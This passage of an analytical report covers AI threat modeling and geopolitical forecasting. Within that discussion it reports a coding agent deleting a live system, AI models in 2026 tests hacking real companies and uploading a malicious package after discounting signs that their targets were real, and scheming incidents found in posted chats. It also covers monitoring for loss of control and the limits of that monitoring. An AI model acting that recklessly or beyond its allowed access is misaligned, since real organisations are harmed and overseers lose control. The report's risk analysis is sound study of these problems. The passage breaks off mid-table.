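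*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, according to a summary by Irregular, a security firm run by one of the report's authors. A company can decide which attackers it wants to withstand, see which methods are open to them, and compare its defences with the matching security level.

The classes describe operations, so the same state agency can appear in two rows, depending on how much effort it puts in. The scheme accounts for intent only through that effort. The company therefore doesn't have to guess at foreign governments' secret plans, but a board deciding whether to pay for SL4 gets no help judging whether a state would bother to attack.

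Advances in AI also make the classes harder to apply, because headcount and budget have become worse guides to what an attacker can do. A gang of ten with a capable model might well manage operations that would have belonged in OC4 two years earlier, though AI models' cheap success against AISI's simulated network doesn't mean that every gang can now match a state agency.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later extended the scheme from weights to insights, the techniques that developers use to build better models, and lists 44 ways to steal them. Insights are harder to lock away than a file of weights because they are scattered across code, messages and people's memories. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, or by leaving a screen in view. The attackers are much the same as those who would steal weights, but they have far more opportunity. RAND calls the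 newer framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, because it sets out the protection that an insight would probably need against a given class of attacker and leaves companies to choose.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version from May 2026, sets requirements for a data centre at the top security level, one that "could plausibly thwart" the highest class of operation. The word "plausibly" is probably unavoidable, because nobody can test an SL5 site against the attackers it is meant to stop. A company can hire people to imitate a criminal gang and try to break in, but it cannot hire a major power's best hackers for a multi-year operation.

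### Turning an adversary model into expected harm

RAND's scheme does not estimate how much harm to expect. In December 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI published a method for estimating the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers were dissatisfied with AI companies' safety frameworks, which set limits on what a model can do but do not estimate the damage that would follow.

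Their basic equation is

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The number of attackers and attempts depends largely on intent. The chance of success depends on both the attackers' capability and the opportunities that the target's defences leave open.

The researchers first chose an actor from RAND's classes, a target and a type of attack. Of the 560 possible combinations, they kept the nine that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI. These ranged from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to leading states conducting espionage.

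Next they split each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. One scenario has a ten-person gang that steals and encrypts the data of a firm with 75 to 250 employees and demands a ransom. The gang has to get through nine uncertain steps. Without AI, the researchers put the chance of success at each between 50% and 90%, given success at the step before. One failure ends the attack, so the overall chance is the product:

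0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

They estimated that ten such gangs make about 200 attempts each a year. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting the firms that refuse to pay. Multiplying these most likely values gives

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

This is the *baseline*, the expected harm if attackers get no useful help from AI. To find out how much AI adds, the researchers asked experts to re-estimate the numbers for AI systems of different abilities. The researchers measured ability with two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, each ranked by difficulty. For a given step, an expert considered five tasks of increasing difficulty and judged, for each one, how likely the gang would be to succeed with full use of an AI that could solve that task and every easier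 one. When a new model comes out, anyone can look up its score and read off the estimated harm without reconvening the experts.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For each number, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a session run by superforecasters and estimated again. A single scenario had ten factors and five tasks, so each person made 50 judgements per round, and the whole process could take up to a month of part-time work.

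That was too expensive to repeat nine times, so the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the others, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, including a former intelligence analyst.

Finally, a computer combined the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. Multiplying best guesses would be simpler but misleading, because many of the ranges are lopsided. The baseline number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be as low as 1 or as high as 40. For ranges like this the researchers used a distribution with an average of

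(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the limits are 1 and 40, the average is (1 + 40 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5. The small chance that there are many more gangs than expected raises the expected harm by about a third.

### Results of the cyber study

With the AI available in October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The biggest proportional rise was for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. The estimates rose further with an AI that could solve every task in both sets. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor drove the results, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. They also found no clear signs that AI would let ransomware gangs move on to bigger companies.

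In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. The closest real case, the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025, suggests otherwise, although Claude did sometimes mislead its operators and the group behind the campaign may belong in the second-highest class of attackers.

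Part of the apparent reduction comes from the arithmetic. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose one of them thinks AI will raise the most likely number of gangs from 10 to 12, with a range of 8 to 16. The average is then (8 + 48 + 16) ÷ 6 = 12, which is lower than the baseline average of 13.5. The model's estimate of harm therefore falls, even though the expert raised the most likely number of gangs.

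Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were close, with an average gap of under 6%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total harm, in places more than ten times as large. If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low, but there is no record of actual harm to show which group was closer.

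### The limits of expert judgement

Some experts made plain mistakes. One gave a figure only a third as high as the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should give a wide range, but the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

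The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. Another likely reason is that the quantities depend on what criminals will decide to do. Computer security experts have good grounds for judging whether an attack would work, but weaker grounds for judging how many people will want to try it.

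Small errors in the step probabilities also compound. If each of the nine probabilities in the ransomware scenario were five percentage points higher, the gang's overall chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 11.7%, and if each were five points lower, it would fall to 3.3%. Few experts could tell a 65% chance from a 70% one, yet the expected harm is more than three times as large when every estimate is five points too high as when every estimate is five points too low.

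The baseline rests on thin data, because criminals don't publish their failures. To estimate attempts, the researchers started from evidence of three or four successful attacks a year. They divided this by an assumed success rate of 10% to get about 35 attempts, then multiplied by ten people to get 350 a year for the gang. They settled on 200, giving more weight to how much work ten people could handle. But some of the evidence counted "affiliates" of ransomware services, which they took to mean individuals here but whole gangs elsewhere in the same model. If the successes belong to gangs, the figure is about 35 attempts a year, well below their low estimate of 75. The assumed success rate also differs from the model's own figure of 6.4%, which would raise the 350 to about 550, above their high estimate of 500.

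Readers can find these problems only because the researchers published the reasoning behind each number, which is the best argument for the method. If a report had rated the threat from ransomware gangs as "significant", nobody could have traced the rating to the meaning of "affiliate". In a small test of this kind of checking, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But the test used only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right figure.

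The model leaves out several things that would matter to a decision. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, so it ignores any safeguards a developer might add. It also ignores how defenders might respond, with or without AI. Finally, it treats the factors as more independent than they are. If AI doubled the success rate, crime would pay better and more gangs would take it up. If the number of gangs also doubled, the harm would quadruple rather than double. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions and suggest relying on the results only for broad comparisons.

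Some of the predictions could still be checked, such as the one that ransomware attacks per gang will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice, once AI can solve all of BountyBench. As with the NCSC's forecast of more attacks, a rise would not show that AI was the cause. Controlled studies comparing people working with and without AI would be a better test of AI's effect, and the researchers hope to register predictions before such studies begin.

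### When the AI system is the suspect

In the cyber study, AI is a tool and people choose the targets. Analysts have much less to go on if the AI system itself may be the adversary. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that existing frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems as autonomous threat actors. Murray and colleagues can also ask how much harm ransomware gangs would do without AI, but loss of control has no such baseline because it could not happen without AI.

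Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt intelligence methods to this problem in *Signals in the Noise*. They wanted to know whether outsiders could detect a loss of control using *open-source intelligence*, the analysis of publicly available information. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations, then used the *Diamond Model* to describe two possible AI adversaries. Security analysts use this model to break an intrusion down into adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim.

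| | Power-seeking agent | Institutional compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Escapes from its developer's control | An institution deploys it in the normal way |
| Intent | Preserves itself and gathers resources as a means to another goal | Pursues the target its operators set, such as lower costs |
| Capability | More than AI systems had fully demonstrated by June 2026 | Already available |
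| Opportunity | Must obtain computing power and money | Comes with the job |
| Main difficulty for analysts | Tracing it once it has left its developer | Recognising that anything is wrong |

Their example of institutional compromise is a defence ministry that uses an AI system to manage military supplies. The system is good at saving money and gives convincing reasons for its decisions, so officials check it less and less. Over six months it reroutes supplies in ways nobody intended. The ministry finds out during a war, when units at the front run short.

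In this case, no one has hostile intent and the system never breaks in anywhere. Bollinger and colleagues consider it the more urgent of the two cases because it needs no new technology. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned to fix a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the best solution, causing a 13-hour outage.

Some writers who call an AI system a "threat actor" acknowledge that the term may lead people to imagine human motives that the system doesn't have. They use it because it gives analysts a ready-made vocabulary for organising evidence. But that vocabulary can also lead analysts to assume what they should be testing, because filling in a box marked "adversary" presupposes that there is one.

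### Signs that outsiders could look for

Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of observable trace and rate each for feasibility and value. Conversations with AI systems that users post online rate well on both. Output that does far more than a task requires also rates well on both, as does output that uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. Unexpected connections to outside computers would be highly informative but are hard to see without regulatory powers. Non-stop activity at an inhuman pace has little value because it is easy to imitate.

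The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went through more than 183,000 of the posted conversations and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last. The study shows that outsiders can collect such evidence on a large scale. The trend is harder to interpret, because people post strange conversations more readily than dull ones, and wider use of AI or greater public interest in scheming would also produce more reports.

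Any screening of this kind will also raise many false alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 AI deployments is really out of control, that 90% of those do far more than their tasks require, and that 2% of ordinary ones do too. Among a million deployments, this sign would appear in 90 of the 100 real cases and in about 20,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. Analysts could use the sign to decide where to look next, but it would be poor grounds for shutting a deployment down.

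Bollinger and colleagues accept that analysts using open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the best evidence is in the private records of AI and cloud companies. They see open-source work as a complement to that evidence that people outside governments and AI companies can do. They also had no confirmed case of loss of control to test their framework on.

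### The test incidents of 2026

Some relevant cases began to appear five weeks after the date on their paper. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

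These incidents were mild by the standards of the loss-of-control literature. Bollinger and colleagues describe a scale from Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, that uses "deviation" for events whose harm falls short of national-level consequences. The incidents would rank no higher than that. They are still a good test of the adversary model, because AI systems did to real organisations what a hostile hacker would do.

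Capability and opportunity explain the incidents well, but intent does not. The models could break into computer systems, and the misconfiguration gave them access to real ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. If a threat is intent multiplied by capability and opportunity, and the models had no intent to harm outsiders, the formula would put the threat at zero even though the incidents happened.

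Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned, which seems right. A driver who speeds through a village to get to work on time has no wish to hurt anyone, and the villagers are still in danger. For AI systems, analysts could replace intent with *propensity*, meaning how often a system takes a harmful action in given circumstances, for whatever reason. Imagine a developer that runs a million tests, of which one in 1,000 has a live connection by mistake, with a model that ignores the signs one time in ten. The developer should expect 100 attacks on real systems:

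1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 100

The developer can cut that number to 10 by checking its connections more carefully or by training the model to give the signs more weight. Neither step requires it to decide whether the model is an enemy. The figures are invented, but a developer could measure both rates.

The incidents also show which warning signs depend on hostile intent. One of the three types of monitoring that Bollinger and colleagues prioritise compares what a system reports with what it does, to detect concealment. On Anthropic's account, this would have found nothing in these four cases. Monitoring for unexpected outside connections would have had a better chance, since it does not depend on the system's motives. The malicious package was in a public repository, which is also on their list of places to monitor.

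According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. This comparison fits the incidents better than that of a hostile outsider because it allows for error. It also emphasises access and the ability to intervene, which a company can control. The same advice would have helped Bollinger and colleagues' defence ministry, but only if someone had noticed the problem in time to intervene.

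Some of the usual protections against insiders do not carry over to AI models. Employers vet staff by looking into their debts, grievances and foreign contacts, none of which a model has. The nearest equivalent is what Bollinger and colleagues call the model's lineage, which covers who built it, how they trained it and where they deployed it. The threat of prison deters many employees but may not deter a model. Employees also differ enough that one person's recklessness seldom spreads through a whole company, whereas copies of a model share the same weights, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them.

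The human adversary and the AI one are partly the same problem, because a reckless model can also be useful to a hostile person. The spies of September 2025 posed as security testers, and in the 2026 incidents real testers wrongly told the models they were in a simulation. In both cases the models acted on a false account of what they were attacking. A model that gives too little weight to signs that a target is real could therefore cause an accident in one company's tests and be easy for a spy to misuse elsewhere.

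Anthropic was investigating its own product, and four cases are too few to show how its models behave in general. Its findings also do not cover Meta's and Google's models, or a separate incident involving Claude that British government testers reported. If a model had hidden its actions well, the record might have looked the same as if it had hidden nothing.

Investigators can run the same task on a model hundreds of times, changing one detail each time, which they could never do with a human suspect. If the model stops when someone tells it plainly that the target is real, the original break-in looks more like a mistake. If it carries on, recklessness is the better explanation. If it stops only when it has reason to think someone is watching, analysts would have grounds to treat it as an adversary.

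## The IARPA forecasting tournament and its successors

Researchers cannot rerun the Syrian civil war to see how often it spreads, as they could rerun a test on an AI model. To measure someone's skill at forecasting such events, they have to collect forecasts on many different events and wait for the results. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, criticised the American intelligence agencies for not doing this systematically with their own estimates. IARPA, which funds research for the agencies, collected forecasts from volunteers and checked them against the results.

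IARPA launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme in 2010 and ran its tournaments from 2011 to 2015. According to its summary, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, IARPA wanted better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgements of many intelligence analysts. Five research teams competed, each recruiting its own forecasters. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that the teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who compared them with one another and with the plain average of a benchmark group.

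The teams answered about 100 questions a year, on subjects such as wars, changes of leader, pandemics and bond yields. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers 199 questions from the first two years. These stayed open for 102 days on average, though one closed after 2 days and another after 418. Forecasters could change their answers until a question closed, and their scores were averaged over the days it was open, so being right early improved their scores.

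ACE's version of the Brier score ran from 0 to 2, because it added the squared error for the event happening to the squared error for it not happening. A 90% forecast that came true scored 0.02 instead of 0.01. Halving ACE's scores makes them comparable with the familiar 0.25 for always answering 50%, and the tournament scores below are on that halved scale. (The two versions are easy to mix up. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, write out ACE's sum for a correct 60% forecast and give the answer as 0.16, but it comes to 0.32.)

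The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament every year. After two years it was about 70% more accurate than the benchmark group, a bigger improvement than the other four teams had made combined.

### What made the forecasts more accurate

The project ran experiments inside the tournament. Its researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a 45-minute online course that taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates when they had them, and watch for overconfidence. They also assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams, whose members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. After the first year, they chose the 60 most accurate people, roughly the top 2%, called them *superforecasters* and put them in five teams of 12.

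The second year's average scores, for questions that stayed open at least a month, were as follows.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut the error by about 8% for people working alone and 12.5% for teams. It made little difference to teams at the start or the end. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports an overall benefit of between 6% and 11% each year from less than an hour of training. Working in a team helped more than training did, cutting the error in the middle two weeks by about a fifth.

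The superforecasters did much better than anyone else. Their forecasts in the first week of a question were about as accurate as those of untrained people working alone in the last week, when much more was known. Participants chose which questions to answer, so some groups might have picked easier ones, but the groups ranked in the same order when Mellers and colleagues compared scores within each question.

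The superforecasters' advantage is harder to explain than to measure, because the researchers put all of them in elite teams and so had no comparison group of equally good forecasters working alone or with ordinary teammates. Some of the advantage must have come from effort. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and they answered more questions. Luck is a poor explanation, because people who had merely been lucky in the first year would have fallen back towards the average in the second, and the superforecasters did not.

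When the researchers later separated the sources of error, they found that more than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing *noise*, meaning random scatter in people's judgements. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, with no news in between, is noisy even if the average of the two is right. The researchers had expected training to work mainly by correcting biases such as overconfidence.

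The best forecasters also made finer distinctions than the vocabulary of intelligence reports allows. When researchers rounded superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points, their accuracy fell significantly. ICD 203 has only seven terms for probability, some covering 25 points, so an analyst that skilled would lose useful information by writing "likely" instead of a number.

Even the best methods could do badly on a single question. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted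 as a yes. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone. The trained teams may still have had the better estimate, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

### Pooling forecasts and pushing them outwards

The project combined its volunteers' answers into a single probability for each question. Its algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then pushed the pooled forecast away from 50%, a step called *extremising*. A common formula is

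pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the pooled forecast and a sets how hard to push. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2, a pooled 70% becomes

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

and a pooled 30% becomes about 16%. A pooled 50% stays where it is.

Pushing the average away from 50% makes sense when forecasters have different information, though it may look overconfident. Suppose two people both start at 50% on whether a government will fall. One hears from a source in the army and the other from a source in parliament, and each moves to 70%. The sources are equally trustworthy and their information is independent. The average forecast is 70%, but someone who had heard from both sources should be more confident than that. Each source multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, the same answer as the formula with a = 2. If both people had talked to the same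 source, 70% would have been right and the average would have needed no adjustment.

The project's results fitted this explanation. A large crowd of people working separately needed the most extremising. Ordinary teams needed less because their members had already exchanged information, and superforecaster teams needed none because they shared so much of what they knew. According to Mellers and colleagues' 2019 chapter, the full algorithm was up to 60% more accurate than a simple average of a control group's forecasts. Pooling therefore mattered at least as much as anything the researchers did to the forecasters.

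The formula can go badly wrong on rare events. With a = 2, it lowers a pooled 3% to about 0.1%. But the argument for pushing towards 0 depends on both forecasters having started from 50%. If they instead start from a base rate of 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises the chance to 3%, someone with both pieces of evidence should be at about 9%. The formula then moves the estimate in the wrong direction and gives a result nearly a hundred times too low. Mellers and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper about extremising forecasts of events where a calm historical record can be deceptive. That warning applies to using the tournament's winning algorithm unchanged on forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

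### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secrets?

The best-known claim about ACE first appeared in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data.

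People who repeat the claim often cite a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with a *prediction market* that American intelligence analysts used on a classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a 60% chance. Over 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

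That study cannot have been Ignatius's source. Fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when the column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They do not know what Ignatius had seen, and they acknowledge that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion.

The study did not test superforecasters against analysts either. Its winning pool included ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and Good Judgment has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that period. The following year, the company compared a superforecaster market with the same pooling method and found no significant difference, but that comparison did not include analysts.

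The research consultancy Arb raised a more damaging objection in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The project had pooled its forecasts with a sophisticated algorithm, while the analysts had traded in a small market that probably had too few participants to work well. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% gap may therefore be due to the algorithm, and pooling the analysts' forecasts the same way might have narrowed it.

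Other differences could have affected the result. The volunteers received modest payments. Analysts could choose which questions to trade on, and one commenter on Arb's review pointed out that a Horn of Africa specialist might have been guessing the rouble's price during a break from work. Goldstein and colleagues picked the project's best method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods were within 2% of the best.

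The study still supports the narrower claim that a large crowd of volunteers with a good algorithm and no access to secrets beat a classified market. This suggests that secrets made less difference than the agencies might have hoped, at least on questions of this kind, where newspapers and past events are often informative. It doesn't show that outsiders would do as well on questions whose answers are mostly hidden, such as how close a foreign laboratory is to a new AI capability.

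### How accurate intelligence professionals are

The analysts' market was also an imperfect guide to how well analysts forecast in their ordinary work. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with conventional intelligence reports. Most reports give no numerical probabilities, so five analysts who had not written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. The market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.188 against 0.252 for the reports.

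David Mandel, whose experiments had found no benefit from ACH, re-examined the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019). He found that the five analysts' own forecasts, made before they read each report, scored 0.194, about the same as the market. After reading the reports, the analysts revised their own forecasts and scored 0.150, which was better than the market, though the difference could have been due to chance.

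The analysts did worst when they had to work out what someone else's report meant. Their readings also tended to follow their own opinions, so an analyst who forecast badly made the reports look bad too. The reports' poor score therefore reflects how hard it is to turn prose into a probability as much as how well their writers understood events. Mandel concluded that the study neither confirmed nor ruled out a benefit from prediction markets. The agencies could settle the matter by giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, but they rarely allow such tests.

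Canadian records give a more direct measure. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated and very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. A larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), again found that analysts forecast very well. If anything, they were underconfident, since events they called likely happened more often than their words implied.

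These results are encouraging, but they leave out forecasts that nobody could score. The researchers could convert only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts in the 2017 study (about 56%) into probabilities. If analysts wrote most vaguely about the questions they found hardest, the scored forecasts would overstate their accuracy. The analysts' scores are also not comparable with those of ACE's volunteers, who answered different questions and could choose which ones to attempt.

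*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that national security officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Jeffrey Friedman, who also co-wrote the criticism of the agencies for not checking their accuracy, collected more than 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials in over forty NATO member and partner countries. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

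Those judgements would have an average Brier score of

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

The officials would have done better by answering 50%. They were especially prone to accepting untrue statements as true. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, which fits the Good Judgment Project's finding that a short course can help.

Friedman's results and the Canadian ones are less contradictory than they look, because they come from different groups working under different conditions. Friedman surveyed officials at military and defence colleges, who answered individually on a wide range of subjects. The Canadian forecasts came from specialists, and colleagues and managers usually review intelligence reports before anyone outside sees them. Mandel has suggested that this accountability makes analysts cautious, and he and Barnes had found more underconfidence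 in forecasts that mattered more for policy. Together, the results suggest a practical problem for warnings about AI. A careful analyst may write "likely" for something nearly certain, and the official who reads it may already be far too sure of something else.

### Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, brought the tournament method into AI policy in 2020 with a public platform called Foretell. It had about 1,000 registered forecasters that October, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) tries to address a weakness of tournaments. A question has to be narrow enough to score, but officials usually want to know about something larger and vaguer, such as whether relations between the United States and China will get worse.

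They solved this by breaking a large question into small ones. They began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in the level of tension with China and the health of the American AI industry. For each scenario, they listed trends that would come before it, then chose statistics to represent each trend. Rising tension, for example, would show up in trade, visas for Chinese citizens, public opinion and military flights. Forecasters predicted the statistics, and CSET compared their predictions with a projection of past data.

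CSET called the difference between the crowd's forecast and the projection the *trend departure*. It measures how far the crowd expects the future to depart from the past trend. To put different statistics on the same scale, CSET divided each difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. The crowd expected trade with China in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was about 0.9. The average across the four measures of tension was 0.6.

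CSET could then say that the crowd expected more tension than past trends implied, but the exact figure depended on which statistics it chose and how it weighted them. Page and colleagues show that giving trade half the weight and Chinese military flights a tenth would raise the figure from 0.6 to 0.8, even with the same forecasts. A larger problem is that forecasters can be right about every statistic and still say little about the scenario. For example, trade might fall because of a pandemic, with no change in how the two governments regard each other.

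Foretell moved to the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security under the name INFER, and then to RAND as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its questions ranged from whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by the end of March 2023 to how many American teams would enter a student biology competition that year. RAND's archive covers all three versions of the platform:

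| | Total |
|---|---|
| Forecasters | 3,433 |
| Forecasts | 200,901 |
| Written explanations | 183,752 |
| Questions published | 409 |
| Questions scored | 298 |

Forecasters gave a written reason about nine times out of ten, so a researcher could study why the crowd was right or wrong as well as how often.

The published evidence on accuracy is much thinner than for ACE. In March 2021, CSET's blog published Michael Page's post "Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results". Beating such projections is a reasonable first test, but an expert on the subject might also beat them, and CSET had planned to compare the crowd with experts. The archive ranks forecasters by relative Brier score, which shows how each did against the others but not how accurate the crowd was. Anyone could calculate the crowd's accuracy on the 298 scored questions, because the archive also records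 each question's outcome and how the crowd's forecast changed over time.

Reputation was an unreliable guide to skill on Foretell. Arb reports that a team including one of its authors finished with a relative score four times better than that of the platform's designated "top forecaster" team. Arb had an obvious interest in reporting this, but the result is a reason not to assume that a good record in one tournament will carry over to another.

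It is also unclear whether the forecasts changed any decision. RAND says it used the crowd's estimates to inform its research and policy analysis, but its archive does not identify a decision that depended on them. Page and colleagues had hoped that forecasts would help officials see exactly where they disagreed and warn them when the world was changing faster than they thought. Neither use would necessarily appear in public records, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that officials ignored the forecasts.

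RAND gives no reason in its archive for closing the platform. Such a platform needs staff and a steady supply of willing forecasters. Four of ACE's five teams had struggled to recruit and keep enough forecasters because the work took about an hour a week. Analysts were also reluctant to give numbers that others could score, although anonymity helped. These problems may not have influenced RAND's decision, but anyone starting a replacement that relied on people would face them.

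### AI forecasters

After ACE, IARPA funded a competition for hybrid methods, which combine human forecasts with statistical models. One team asked people to predict figures such as the price of petrol in Nairobi and gave them a model's forecast to work with. The combination was more accurate than people alone.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a summer tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. By November AI forecasters equalled or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the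 specialised systems.

Robert de Neufville had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the change. He is still careful about what the results prove. On ForecastBench, parity meant the difference between AI and people was too small to distinguish from chance. He compares the Metaculus results to exhibition matches because they were not strict head-to-head tests.

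AI's main advantage is that it can do far more research than a person. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. It can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer, so officials could seldom ask it more than a few questions. With an AI forecaster, they could ask hundreds, including what would make an event more or less likely, and ask them again whenever the news changed.

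Many of the questions that matter most to officials are *conditional*, such as how likely a serious accident would be if a government required safety tests for AI models. In 2010 IARPA listed conditional forecasts among ACE's aims. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute was preparing a better test.

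A correct conditional forecast can still mislead an official about what a policy would do. Suppose dangerous and calm years are equally common, and a government is more likely to require safety tests in a dangerous year.

| | Dangerous year | Calm year |
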